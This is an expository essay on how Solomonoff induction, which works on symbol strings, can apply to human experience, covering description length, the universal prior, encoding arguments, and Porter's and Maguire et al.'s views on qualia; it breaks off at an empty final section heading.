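# The Qualia Problem in Universal Induction: How Experience Relates to Symbol Strings

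## The question and the formal tools it concerns

The qualia problem in universal induction is the question of how a theory of learning whose only data are strings of symbols can apply to people, whose evidence seems to consist of experiences. The theory is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It describes an ideal predictor that assigns a weight to every pattern a computer program could produce, favors patterns with shorter programs, and adjusts the weights as data arrive. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* (Lang, 2025) presents it as a theoretical ideal for predicting any sequence that a computable process generates.

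The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the problem in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012), a list posted on the forum LessWrong of puzzles about a theory that Dai otherwise thought was on the right track. Most of the list concerns logic and the measurement of complexity. In a two-sentence entry, Dai points out that the theory works on symbols such as bits while human perceptions consist of "qualia", and asks, "How is Solomonoff Induction supposed to work for us?" A commenter replied that bits can represent any input, so qualia are irrelevant. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a longer list by Dai, still includes Solomonoff induction and links to the 2012 puzzles.

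### Qualia, and three questions in one

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Someone with a heavy cold who drinks their usual morning coffee cannot taste its flavour, even though the coffee is the same as yesterday's and they know it is coffee. The flavour as they experienced it yesterday is a quale (the singular of qualia).

Philosophers find qualia hard to place in a physical description. A physical account of coffee drinking lists the molecules, the receptors in the nose, the nerve impulses, and the remark "that's good". It explains each item by its composition and what it does. The flavour doesn't seem to be on the list, and a longer list would only have more items of the same sort. A person born without a sense of smell could memorise the list and still, it seems, not know what coffee tastes like. Some philosophers conclude that physical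 descriptions omit a real feature of the world. Others think the person lacks only an ability, or a second way of thinking about facts already on the list, and a few deny that qualia as usually described exist at all. Dai's question arises on all these views, because people do learn from what they see and taste, and anyone who applies Solomonoff induction to people has to say what string they are learning from.

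Dai's two sentences contain three questions, and an answer to one of them need not settle the others:

1. How do perceptions become symbols?
2. How does a modelled world, such as a simulated physical universe, yield those particular symbols?
3. Once there is a string, and a world that yields it, has the description left out anything about the experience?

Expositions of universal induction usually start after perceptions have been turned into symbols. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) discuss a learner who wonders whether all ravens are black. The learner's data form a string over four symbols, one each for black ravens, non-black ravens, black non-ravens, and non-black non-ravens, so someone must classify each object before the mathematics begins. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) takes the same step more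 generally. He defines complexity for strings and, for any other object, uses the complexity of "some standard code" for it, but there is no agreed standard code for how a raven looks.

The question about the modelled world arises even for a machine whose code is settled, such as a robot whose engineer has decided how its camera turns light into numbers. A program that simulates the robot's whole universe doesn't output only those numbers, because the universe contains much more than one camera's readings. The program needs another part that finds the camera and reads its output. Neither the code nor this extra part shows whether seeing red is like anything for the robot. Conversely, a philosopher who is sure that nothing about experience has been left out must still explain which events in a brain make up the string.

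### Programs and description length

A symbol string is a finite or infinite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet, usually 0 and 1. A program is also a string, and a universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Fixing a universal machine U fixes the language in which people measure the length of programs. The description length of a string x, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x:

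K(x) = min { length(p) : U(p) = x }

Rathmanner and Hutter compare two strings of a thousand digits. The first is a thousand 9s, which a one-line loop can print. The second is random, and the shortest program that prints it has to contain the digits themselves. The first string therefore has a far smaller K than the second.

The choice of U affects these lengths, though only up to a point. Suppose V is another universal machine. Because V can imitate any computer, some program on V, an interpreter, makes V behave exactly like U. Put that interpreter in front of the shortest U-program for x, and V outputs x. So the description length on V is at most the description length on U plus the length of the interpreter, and the same argument runs the other way round. This gives the invariance theorem: for any two universal machines there is a constant c such that

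|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

The constant depends on the two machines and not on the string.

This reassurance is limited, because c can be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter concede that for any string, some universal machine gives it a description length of 1, because the string can be built into the machine. They would rule out such machines as unnatural, and suggest calling a machine natural if a short interpreter for it exists on an agreed reference machine. They also admit that there is no agreed reference machine and that choosing the most natural one is circular. In *Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) shows that the order of the choices matters. For two fixed machines, the difference in description length per symbol shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer, but if the string is fixed before the machines are chosen, the difference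 can be any size. Since a lifetime of perception is a single finite string, an argument that compares description lengths for one person's experience needs a justification for its choice of machine, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### The universal prior, with a string worked by hand

Solomonoff's central object is a probability for every string, the universal prior M. To get M(x), take every program whose output begins with x, give each the weight 2^(−length), and add up:

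M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal here if removing bits from its end would stop it from producing x. Without that condition, the sum would count the same program many times, each with different useless bits added to the end.

M(x) is the probability that the universal machine's output begins with x when fair coin flips generate its program. The flips produce any particular n-bit program with probability 2^(−n). Short programs get more weight because fewer flips have to match, so the preference for simple strings doesn't have to be added as a separate rule.

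Prediction is then ordinary conditional probability. After seeing x, the probability that y comes next is

M(xy) / M(x)

A toy machine with four kinds of program illustrates the calculation. It reads and prints bits in the right way but is far too limited to be universal. The table gives each kind's contribution to M for the string 01 and for its two possible continuations.

| Program | What the machine prints | M(01) | M(010) | M(011) |
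|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 010101… forever | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 000000… forever | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 011011… forever | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 111, then any bits | a copy of those bits | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Total | | 21/32 | 33/64 | 9/64 |

The last kind of program is three bits longer than the string it copies, so its contribution halves with each added symbol. It corresponds to the hypothesis that the data have no pattern.

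After the string 01, the predictor gives the next symbol 0 a probability of (33/64) ÷ (21/32) = 11/14, or about 0.79. Most of that comes from the one-bit program. Suppose the next symbol is 1. The one-bit program predicted wrongly and is permanently eliminated, leaving the three-bit program with weight 1/8 and the copying program with weight 1/64. By the same arithmetic, the probability that the following symbol is 0 is 17/18, or about 0.94. A single wrong prediction has moved most of the confidence from the one-bit program's pattern to the three-bit program's. The total for a string also stays close to the contribution of its shortest program alone. For 011, the total is 9/64, of which the three-bit program contributes 8/64. Short programs also dominate the sum on a universal machine, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

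Unlike the toy machine, a universal machine has infinitely many programs, and some of them stall. A program that prints 01 and then computes forever without printing again adds to M(01) but not to M(010) or M(011). The probabilities of the two continuations can therefore sum to less than 1, and mathematicians call an assignment that allows this a semi-measure. Dividing each probability by their sum at every step makes them sum to 1.

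This arithmetic does not depend on what the symbols stand for. A 1 could record a black raven or a sunrise, as in Rathmanner and Hutter's examples, or the taste of coffee, and the fractions in the table would be the same.

### How well the predictor does

The main theorem about M concerns data from a computable source. A source μ is a rule that gives the probability of each next symbol after each possible past, and it is computable if some program calculates those probabilities. A coin with a computable bias qualifies, and so does a program that prints one fixed sequence. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for the rule. Take the squared difference between M's probability for a symbol and the true one, add this up over all possible next symbols and all moments from the first to infinity, and average over the sequences that μ might produce. The total, as Rathmanner and Hutter report,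 is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. With only two symbols, and with M's leak repaired, the errors on 0 and on 1 are equal and opposite, so counting the error on just one of them halves the bound:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ), up to a constant

An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if its terms approach zero, so M's probabilities converge to the true ones with probability 1.

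The reason is easiest to see when the source is a program of K bits that prints one fixed sequence. That program contributes 2^(−K) to M for every opening stretch of the sequence, so M is at least 2^(−K) for a stretch of any length. M of a stretch is also the product of the probabilities p that M assigns to each symbol in turn. Taking logarithms shows that the sum of −ln p over all the predictions is at most K ln 2. Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, the amounts by which the predictions fall short of certainty also sum to at most K ln 2. For a thousand-bit program, this bound is about 693, however many symbols are predicted.

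A bound of that size would be of little use if the errors could occur at any time. Rathmanner and Hutter therefore consider a sequence that repeats one complicated image of about a million bits. Before the predictor has seen any data, the bound is on the order of a million. After it has seen the image once, the bound on further errors falls to almost nothing, because a program that already has the image needs only an instruction to copy it.

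All this assumes that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter think this assumption covers every physical system known to science, while allowing that people can debate "imprecise ideas such as love or consciousness". Sterkenburg regards the claim about nature as hard to evaluate, and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face. The theory can partly handle uncomputable sources. If any computable predictor does well on one, M does nearly as well, with an additional loss proportional to that predictor's description length. This helps anyone who suspects that experience has no computable source, though they still have to encode the experience as a string before the result applies.

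### What the theory is now thought to establish

No algorithm computes M. Finding M(01) exactly requires knowing which of infinitely many programs will ever print 01, and no general method can determine that. Running more programs for longer raises the total towards M(01), but one can't tell how far below the true value it still is. Predictions are harder to approximate, because each one is a ratio of two such totals and can rise or fall as the calculation proceeds. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no algorithm can approximate the predictions steadily from below.

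No predictor, however it is defined, can be both computable and universal, meaning that it eventually learns every computable sequence. Sterkenburg builds the chapter around a simplified version of an argument for this that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable predictor, one can construct a sequence by calculating the predictor's prediction at each step and writing down a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, since this procedure computes it, but the predictor never learns it.

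People who work on the theory disagree about how much this matters. Rathmanner and Hutter argued in 2011 that Solomonoff had solved the problem of inductive inference, and that M is valuable as a gold standard even though it can't be reached, just as perfect play is for designers of chess programs. Sterkenburg accepts the mathematics but rejects most of the conclusions its admirers draw from it.

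One consequence is that the supposed justification of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, fails. Replacing the fair coin in the definition of M with a biased one gives exactly the same family of priors, with suitable machines, though weight no longer tracks program length so neatly. These priors are reliable because each gives every hypothesis in a very large class some fixed share of the weight. Simplicity is one way to describe how the shares are distributed, but Sterkenburg finds no role for it in the proof.

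Sterkenburg also criticises the use of Solomonoff's method as a gold standard. For any computable learning method, someone can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's, so advice to approximate the ideal excludes nothing. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, had already found a conflict between the two usual defences. Defenders answer the objection that M depends on the choice of machine by saying that different priors converge as data accumulate, and they answer the objection that M is uncomputable by saying that computable approximations exist. But two computable approximations need not converge on the same predictions, so a defender who relies on approximations can no longer appeal to convergence. Sterkenburg concludes that every method anyone can run has restrictive assumptions built in, and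 that researchers would do better to study those assumptions than to pursue universality.

This criticism seems right about Solomonoff induction as practical guidance, but it does not undermine the precise definition or the strong theorem about an ideal that nobody can carry out. It makes Dai's question somewhat less urgent, since the question presupposes that the ideal has some bearing on how people should reason. Dai asked in the same post whether Solomonoff induction is an ideal or only a good approximation to one. The question remains, though, because a more modest learner with a short list of hypotheses about a string would face the same puzzle about where the string comes from. The criticism does more damage to arguments that use description length to decide between theories of experience, because they rely on the simplicity reading and on a choice of machine, the parts of the theory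 that Sterkenburg finds weakest.

### From predicting to acting

Solomonoff induction only makes predictions. Marcus Hutter extended it to AIXI, an agent that also acts, which many discussions of the qualia problem take as their model of an ideal reasoner. In each cycle, AIXI sends an action to its environment, which returns a percept made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. AIXI considers every program that, given the actions so far, would have printed the percepts so far, and weights each by 2^(−length), as in the universal prior. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed final cycle, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way. Like M, AIXI is uncomputable. Its candidate programs describe only the environment, so it has no model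 of its own computation. Hutter allows any finite set of percepts fixed in advance, and the method of turning light into symbols is also settled before AIXI's first cycle.

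## The view that any faithful encoding is enough

In the comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, timtyler dismissed qualia as irrelevant because bits can represent any input. Another commenter wrote that our perceptions have "some neurological representation", but later withdrew the remark. The second remark supports the first, because if everything a person perceives corresponds to a state of their brain, someone could in principle record those states as bits and run Solomonoff induction on the record.

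The commenter torekp objected that this depends on how minds work. If the brain computes with continuously varying quantities, a string of bits might only approximate people's reasoning, and their conclusions might become digital only late, when they put them into words. timtyler replied that discrete systems can approximate analogue ones to any precision. torekp granted this for machines, having never needed more than 12 bits of precision for an engineering purpose, but pointed out that Dai had asked about people. timtyler finally replied that there is no credible evidence that people aren't digital, and that a difference nobody can detect probably belongs to "vacuous philosophy".

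Neither of them argued that one choice of bits is as good as another. The answer needs that argument, because a perception can be written as bits in infinitely many ways and Dai could reasonably ask which one to use. A good argument follows from the theory itself.

### What a change of encoding costs

Suppose that a computable source μ generates someone's data in one encoding, and that a rule f rewrites the data in another. Let f be computable and reversible, so that no distinction disappears. The rewritten data have a source of their own, μ′. To calculate the probability that the rewritten data begin with some string y, a program adds up μ's probabilities for all the original data that f would turn into something beginning with y. That program needs a copy of μ, a copy of f, and some fixed instructions for combining them, so

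K(μ′) ≤ K(μ) + K(f) + O(1)

where O(1) stands for a constant that depends only on the universal machine. The new encoding therefore raises the bound on total expected squared error by at most (ln 2 / 2)·K(f), again up to a constant. If f takes 20 bits to describe, that is 20 × 0.347, or about 6.9. A completely confident wrong prediction has a squared error of 1, so the price of the new encoding is at most about seven such mistakes over an unlimited future.

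A theorem in Sterkenburg's chapter gives a similar result without assuming that experience has a computable source. It measures errors by log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability a predictor gave to the symbol that came next. A correct prediction made with certainty has zero loss, and a coin toss has a loss of one bit. If a predictor averages over a pool of other predictors, giving the i-th a starting weight w(i), its total loss on any sequence exceeds the i-th predictor's by at most −log₂ w(i). As with M, this is because the average can't be smaller than w(i) times the i-th predictor's probability for the data. If the weights are 2^(−K), translating a predictor into the new encoding lowers its weight by a factor of about 2^K(f) at worst, so the extra loss is at most about K(f) bits. For a 20-bit f, this equals the loss from guessing twenty symbols by tossing a coin.

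These guarantees depend on the machine being universal. The toy machine that predicted 010101… so quickly has no program for 101010… apart from the ones that copy their input. If the 0s and 1s in its data are swapped, the machine gives every next symbol a probability of one half. A universal machine has a program that runs the rest of its input and flips every symbol of the output, so the swap adds at most that program's length to the shortest program for the data.

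The extra program length also depends on how arbitrary the encoding is. If a diary of flavours uses eight codes, they can be reassigned in 40,320 ways, and a program can specify any one of those ways in 16 bits, plus a short instruction for applying it. A random reassignment of a thousand codes needs about 8,500 bits, which raises the bound on squared error by nearly 3,000 but leaves it finite.

So timtyler was right in a precise sense. Two learners who use the ideal predictor on differently encoded records of the same life will, after a limited amount of error, predict equally well. This is also why expositions of the theory can start from strings. Sterkenburg is more guarded, and says that bit prediction might have a claim to being truly universal "to the extent that" other learning problems can be coded back into it. The qualification matters because the argument above compares two strings,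 and a perception is not obviously a string.

### Encodings that lose a distinction

The calculation of μ′ does not assume that f is reversible. If f discards information, the rewritten data still have a computable source, and the predictor still converges to that source's probabilities. But the connection between predicting the record well and predicting experience well is weaker.

If a lamp shows red or orange at random and a bell rings after every orange, someone who sees the lamp can predict the bell perfectly. But if the scene is encoded with one symbol for both colours, the bell rings half the time in the record, with nothing to predict it, and the ideal predictor settles on a probability of one half. This is complete success by the theorem's standard, because the theorem measures errors against the true probabilities for the recorded string, and in that string the bell's true probability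 is also one half.

The coffee drinker with a cold is a simpler case. A diary that records only whether they drank coffee each morning reads the same with the cold as without it. A predictor could get every entry right without any information about flavour. This is why the deflationary answer has to say "any faithful encoding" rather than "any encoding".

### Continuous quantities

torekp's objection raises the possibility that no faithful encoding of perception exists. Twelve bits distinguish 4,096 levels of a quantity, and if the quantity varies continuously, every level covers infinitely many different values. timtyler's reply was that one can always use more bits. Whether this is good enough depends on whether small differences stay small.

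In some systems, forecasts of the distant future don't improve, however closely a reading approximates the current value. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is doubled at every step and its whole-number part is dropped. In binary, this moves every digit one place to the left and removes the first. Anyone who knew the exact starting value could predict every later value. A learner with 12-digit readings can predict the first eleven digits of the next reading from the last eleven of the current one, but the twelfth is new, and for a typical starting value the new digits look like coin tosses. Readings with 24 digits extend the forecast by 12 steps but don't improve it beyond that.

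This would matter for people only if later perceptions depended on such fine digits of earlier ones. If noise in the nerve cells swamps everything beyond, say, the twelfth digit, then the brain cannot use what the record leaves out, and timtyler has the stronger argument about prediction. But whether noise does this is an empirical question about brains, and the fact that bits can approximate anything doesn't settle it.

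Requiring the encoding to be computable also raises a stricter difficulty. An algorithm that reads a real number receives better and better approximations to it and must produce its output after finitely many, so it must give the same output for all inputs close enough to that number. If it wrote 0 for some values in a continuous range and 1 for others, there would be a boundary between them, and no finite approximation to an input exactly on the boundary could settle which to write. An algorithm that always answers, and whose answer depends only on the value, must therefore give the same answer across the whole range. This means that no exact computable rule can turn a continuous quantity into bits and preserve any distinction between its values.

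Practical converters avoid this by returning either of two neighbouring codes when a value is near a boundary, which is acceptable in engineering. But the f in the theorem maps strings to strings, so the theorem does not cover the step from a continuous perception to the first string.

### Faithful encodings that disagree about tomorrow

Even when every encoding is faithful and digital, the bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman shows how bad this can be. He defined "grue" to apply to things observed before a certain time if they are green, and to other things if they are blue.

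Suppose a person inspects emeralds one after another and writes 0 for green and 1 for blue. A second record uses the same symbols up to the n-th emerald and swaps them afterwards, where n is an arbitrary number near a million. The rule that turns one record into the other is computable and reversible, and specifying it takes about 20 bits, the length of n in binary. After n green emeralds, both records consist of n zeros. Given either record, the ideal predictor assigns a high probability to 0 as the next symbol, which means green in the first record and blue in the second.

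So the same predictor, given the same experiences under two faithful encodings, makes contradictory predictions about the next experience, both with great confidence. The theorem permits this. If the next emerald is green, the predictor with the second record will have given that outcome a probability of about one in a million, for a log loss of about 20 bits. That uses up the extra loss the theorem allows, and the predictor will soon recover. But the recovery doesn't help a person whose only important decision came at emerald n + 1.

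We can't choose between the records by preferring the simpler encoding, because K(f) doesn't determine which one is simpler. The same flip turns each record into the other, so each is equally complex relative to the other. A better reason to prefer the first record is that it uses the same symbol for emeralds that look the same, but how emeralds look is the sort of fact timtyler called irrelevant. A deflationist could appeal instead to the wavelength of the light or the response in the optic nerve, without mentioning qualia. Either way, the encoding has to reflect some similarity among the things encoded, which faithfulness alone doesn't require.

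### The choice of encoding is a choice of machine

The emerald example raises the same problem as the earlier choice of a universal machine. Attaching the flipping rule to the output of a universal machine U gives another universal machine, V, whose prior for the second record equals U's prior for the first. Anyone free to choose the encoding is therefore free to choose the machine, so the deflationary answer faces every difficulty about that choice.

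Commenters under *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* disagreed about how serious these are. One argued that every language has a bias. In this commenter's view, English favours explanations in terms of minds, Turing machines favour worlds made of discrete cells, and another basis would favour continuous mathematics. pengvado noted that a machine could need a gigabyte of code for the simplest logical operation, but did not really doubt that the machine Turing used is within a few thousand bits of the "right" one, "whatever that means". If the gap is 3,000 bits, the bound on squared error rises by about 1,040. That seems tolerable for a predictor that sees millions of symbols, but the emerald example shows why it is not tolerable for every single prediction.

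Neth's dilemma for Solomonoff prediction is a further problem for anyone who wants to use a computable approximation. A computable predictor assigns probability zero to the sequence that Putnam's construction builds against it, but a different computable predictor may give that sequence a positive probability. When one does, Neth uses a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart to show that this second predictor must also assign positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement. A defender might reply that the approximations are only tools for calculating and that their real probabilities are the uncomputable ones, but Neth doubts that a physical agent can have uncomputable probabilities.

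Part of the re-encoding argument still holds. Sterkenburg's loss bound applies to any pool of predictors, so a computable learner can include each of its hypotheses in both of two encodings, and the uncertainty about which encoding is in use adds only a fixed amount to its loss. It can't do this for all encodings at once. For any two computable sequences, some reversible encoding turns one into the other, so a learner that could handle every encoding would learn every computable sequence, which Putnam's argument rules out. A learner that can actually be run has to start with a limited list of encodings, which someone has to choose.

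A proposal on LessWrong uses a human brain as the reference machine. A person in an empty room with an endless notebook would read instructions in English and write out an encoding of sensory data. If the person can follow an instruction such as "run this program on the rest of the message", the machine is universal. The proposal has some appeal as an answer to Dai because a brain already contains whatever knowledge connects descriptions with experiences.

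Although "the woman at the end of the street is a witch, and she did it" becomes a very short hypothesis, the instructions must still specify what she did in enough detail to reproduce the data, and blaming her doesn't shorten that part. A more serious objection is that the machine is supposed to represent what a learner assumes before seeing any evidence, but an adult brain has already learned a great deal, so the machine will favour whatever that brain has come to believe. A further problem for Dai's question is that the proposal leaves the person in the room to decide how to record a colour or a flavour as marks in a notebook.

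### Deciding what to record

Calling an encoding faithful presupposes a list of the distinctions it must preserve. An engineer supplies that list for a camera, but people who agree about all the mathematics above still disagree about what belongs on the list for a person.

Suppose two researchers want to encode a minute of someone's experience. One believes experience is a pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field, and the other believes it depends only on which computation the brain carries out. The second researcher would record the steps of the computation, and the first would object that the record omitted details of the field that affect how things feel. If the first researcher recorded the field, the second would object that the record contained pages of irrelevant physics. A commenter raised this difficulty in a later LessWrong discussion about whether simplicity favours one of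 these theories over the other, and asked whether there was any common ground.

The commenter suggested recording everything, down to the last quantum fluctuation. The string would then include every distinction that either researcher cares about. But it would consist largely of thermal noise, and a theory of consciousness would have to account for the noise as well as the experience. The commenter thought this unfair to a theory that was never meant to be physics. The string would also contain far more than the person perceives, since nobody is aware of molecules jostling in their own brain. A full record of the brain doesn't specify which parts are the person's evidence, and a learner who conditions on all of it is no longer learning from what that person saw and tasted.

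## The view that symbol strings leave experience out

Even if the two researchers agreed on a record that kept every distinction either of them cared about, it might still leave out what the experience was like. Mitchell Porter argued for this view on LessWrong in *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology* (2012). Three researchers in Ireland later published a similar-sounding theorem, that no program can produce unified experience, but it conflicts with Porter's argument. Porter thinks a computer could simulate whatever a conscious brain does, and the theorem would rule that out if it applied to brains.

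### Porter's argument

Porter wrote for people who hoped to design an AI with a correct picture of the world. He thought they relied too much on what he calls "computational epistemology", the search for the smallest state machine that could have produced the data. A state machine is a list of states, with rules for which state follows which and what the machine outputs.

The smallest machine for the string 010101… has two states. One outputs 0 and leads to the other, which outputs 1 and leads back. This description fits both a lamp that flashes every other second and a person whose tooth throbs every other second. Solomonoff induction averages over many programs instead of picking a single machine, but every program in the average also fits both cases, so the averaging doesn't affect Porter's point.

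His argument runs as follows:

1. Experience is part of reality and has qualities such as colour and pain, so those qualities are part of reality.
2. A computational description covers only the causal roles of states, meaning what brings each state about and what it brings about in turn.
3. Computational epistemology yields only descriptions of this kind. It can establish that Z probably caused Y and Y caused X.
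4. So a learner with no other method could have a perfect causal model of someone in pain and not know that one of the states in the model is pain.
5. People do know what pain is like, so they have some other way of knowing things.
6. A reasoner without that other way can't reach a richer ontology (an inventory of what exists) that includes such qualities, because every improvement to its model is another state machine.

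Porter thinks that transcendental phenomenology, the philosophical school of Edmund Husserl, has made the most progress on this other way of knowing. A phenomenologist describes an experience only as it presents itself, without guessing about neurons. Porter recommends thinking for a while "like a systematic solipsist", as if only appearances existed, and asking what exists. If you do this while seeing and hearing a friend, you find visual sensations, auditory sensations, a concept of the friend, and a belief that both kinds of sensation come from the same person. These parts are related in ways like belonging to a common perception, whereas particles in a brain are related in ways like being three angstroms apart. Porter concludes that we can't simply equate the two. He guesses that the conscious mind is a single quantum-entangled object somewhere in the brain, but says his criticisms of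 the standard theories don't depend on this.

The appeal to phenomenology adds less than Porter suggests. He calls phenomenology a strong candidate for the final answer in philosophy, but admits that he hasn't reproduced or verified its claims. A careful description of an experience is also a list of parts and relations, which a symbol string can record as well as it records anything else. If the string leaves something out, it leaves out what the words in the list refer to, and people know that before doing any phenomenology.

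Several commenters disputed the last step. One suggested that a machine could search at random through possible ontologies, and so reach any that people can. Porter agreed that designers could give an AI axioms linking physical states to feelings, and that it might then reason about feelings no human has had, such as "meta-meta-pain". But Porter argued that someone would have to tell the AI that state X is pain, and that unless it was conscious it still wouldn't really know what being in that state was like. Another commenter asked why an AI couldn't look for whatever causes people to say "I think I have qualia". Porter replied that the AI would at most form a concept of the thing that makes people talk about appearances.

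This is a large concession, because an AI with that concept could locate the thing in the brain and work out everything it does. One commenter doubted that such a machine would stay committed to a false theory of mind just because it had no feelings of its own. Porter's claim is more plausible in a narrower form, that the machine can learn everything about the states people call pain except what it is like to be in them.

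### Java classes and the Evening Star

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose research institute Porter was criticising, called the argument a category error. He compared Porter to someone who thinks our knowledge of circuit design is incomplete because it can't account for Java classes, the templates Java programs use to create objects. Chips run Java programs without any extra ingredient, even though chip designers don't mention Java classes.

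The comparison works only if qualia, like Java classes, are defined by what they do. A person with the full state of the chip and enough patience could work out which Java classes a program uses from what they do in it. If pain is also a matter of what a state does, a patient enough reader of the state machine could find the pain. Porter denies that pain is like this. He thinks every attempt to define qualia by physical or computational properties has failed. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore assumes the point in dispute, though Porter supports his own side with little more than an appeal to what experience is like.

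Another commenter asked where Porter had explained why qualia can't fit into a state machine. The commenter granted that no mathematical object designed by people seems to have had qualia so far, but considered this weak evidence that none could. Elsewhere in the thread, Porter says that state machines can have qualia, because anything with qualia has states that cause one another and is therefore a state machine. He claims that the description of the machine wouldn't reveal the qualia to a reader who didn't already have a concept of them.

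Porter was less careful in another comment, where he wrote that a world described in purely physical or computational terms doesn't contain qualia, since the description wouldn't refer to them. A commenter called this a non sequitur. A list of the thousand brightest objects in the night sky can include Venus without mentioning the Evening Star, but the sky still contains the Evening Star, because it is Venus. Porter replied that he had been outlining an argument, not making it in full.

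The commenter is right that one of the states in the machine may be pain even if the description never uses the word. Porter's claim about knowledge is harder to dismiss. Someone who knows that "the Evening Star" means the bright object in the west after sunset can find it on the list if the list gives positions. To find pain in the same way, they would need to define pain by what it does, and Porter thinks any such definition misses what pain is like.

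Porter also has to explain his own certainty. A commenter asked what to make of the argument if Porter turned out to be an upload, a simulation of a human brain on ordinary hardware. Porter doesn't believe that simulating qualia produces them, so he answered that someone would have built an implausibly good simulation, in which an unconscious part played the causal role of consciousness. But that simulated Porter would write the same post and be just as sure, wrongly, that he had experiences. Porter is right that this isn't a contradiction, though it means his confidence has to come from having the experience, which he can't put in a post, and not from any reasoning he shares with the simulation.

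If Porter is right, Solomonoff induction still works for people as a method of prediction. He holds that qualia belong to a causal process that a computer could simulate, which is the kind of source the convergence theorem requires. But people who drink coffee know what it tastes like without having learned it from a string, so they would know something that Dai's ideal reasoner doesn't.

### Borderline cases

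Later in the thread, Porter added an argument against functionalism, the theory that an experience is whatever state plays a certain causal role. Suppose a person sees a flash of red when enough copies of some molecule take part in a process in their brain, and that a thousand copies are enough but one is not. In a row of a thousand people, the first has one active copy, the second has two, and so on. If there is no exact threshold, there is no fact about whether the person with 569 copies sees red, which Porter finds absurd. Engineers can tolerate a transistor halfway between 0 and 1 because they care only about the device's behaviour and can make such states rare, but a theory of experience has to cover every physically possible state.

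Commenters replied that experiences come in degrees. Porter said each degree is still a definite experience, so the law connecting physical states with experiences must be exact. One commenter suggested that having qualia might be like connectedness in a network, which is an exact property even when a network is only barely connected. Porter asked for a concrete physical example, and the commenter offered distances and angles between particles in a Newtonian universe. Porter imagined a computer built from orbiting bodies in that universe, in which a 1 means that a probe swings round a large mass and returns to its sender. A probe that turns through 179.999999 degrees should count as returning and one that turns through 90 degrees shouldn't, but any exact cut-off in between is arbitrary.

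Porter takes the arbitrariness as evidence that functionalism is the wrong sort of theory. It is some evidence, but an exact law of nature could contain an arbitrary-looking number. As Porter says, the difficulty affects any theory that identifies experiences with large-scale physical processes, such as the firing of a group of neurons, and not just theories about strings or programs.

### A theorem about unified experience

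In *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016) start from the unity of experience and build on integrated information theory, in which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi explains consciousness by how a system binds its information together. Their example is an electronic nose that sorts scented candles in a factory. Maguire et al. argue that even with a database of a million smells, when people can distinguish more than 10,000, the nose wouldn't really smell lemon, because its response to lemon would be the same if someone deleted the other 999,999 entries. An engineer could also erase its record of one lemon candle without changing any others, whereas a surgeon who tried to remove a woman's memory of smelling lemon would find it entangled with the rest of her memories.

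To make this precise, let f be the rule that turns a stimulus z into the state f(z) that it leaves in memory. Write K(a | b) for the length of the shortest program that outputs a when it has b as an extra input, and |z| for the length of z. The "edit difficulty" of f at z is

ed(z) = min K(f(z) | f(z′)) / K(f(z)), over all z′ ≠ z with K(z | z′) ≤ log |z|

The condition on the right restricts z′ to stimuli similar to z. The edit difficulty is near 0 if a short patch turns the memory of some similar stimulus into the memory of z, and near 1 if every such memory is almost useless for constructing f(z). The rule f is "integrating" if it is one-to-one (different stimuli always leave different states) and its edit difficulty stays above some fixed ε > 0 for every stimulus.

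An earlier paper by the same group, *Is Consciousness Computable?* (Maguire, Moser and colleagues, 2014), gives the reason for requiring a one-to-one rule. It discusses a formal account of integration whose standard example is the XOR gate, a circuit that outputs 1 exactly when its two input bits differ. The output can't be predicted from either input alone, so the gate combines them completely, but two bits go in and only one comes out. A brain that combined new stimuli with old memories in this way would keep destroying the memories. Maguire and colleagues therefore assume that memory is "vastly nonlossy", since repeated retrieval would otherwise make memories decay.

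The theorem is that no computable rule is integrating. Suppose a program computes f, and z′ is a long string z with its first bit flipped. Anyone who has f(z′) can construct f(z). They run f on every string in turn until one gives f(z′), which must be z′ because f is one-to-one. They flip its first bit to get z, then run f on z. The length of these instructions, c, is the same for every z, so the edit difficulty is at most c / K(f(z)). If c is 1,000 bits and f(z) has a description length of a million bits, this bound is 0.001. A one-to-one rule has infinitely many outputs, so their description lengths have no upper limit, and the ratio eventually falls below any ε. The 2016 paper extends the proof to programs that never finish on some inputs.

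If brains did use an integrating rule, the deflationary answer to Dai would be weaker. The rule f is an encoding, and re-encoding is guaranteed to add only limited error when the encoding is computable. An integrating rule would not be computable, so a predictor that did well on a record of the stimuli would not be guaranteed to do well on a record of the memories they left. Maguire and colleagues conclude that we must give up either the idea that people have integrated consciousness or the idea that our language can express consciousness objectively.

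### Whether the theorem applies to brains

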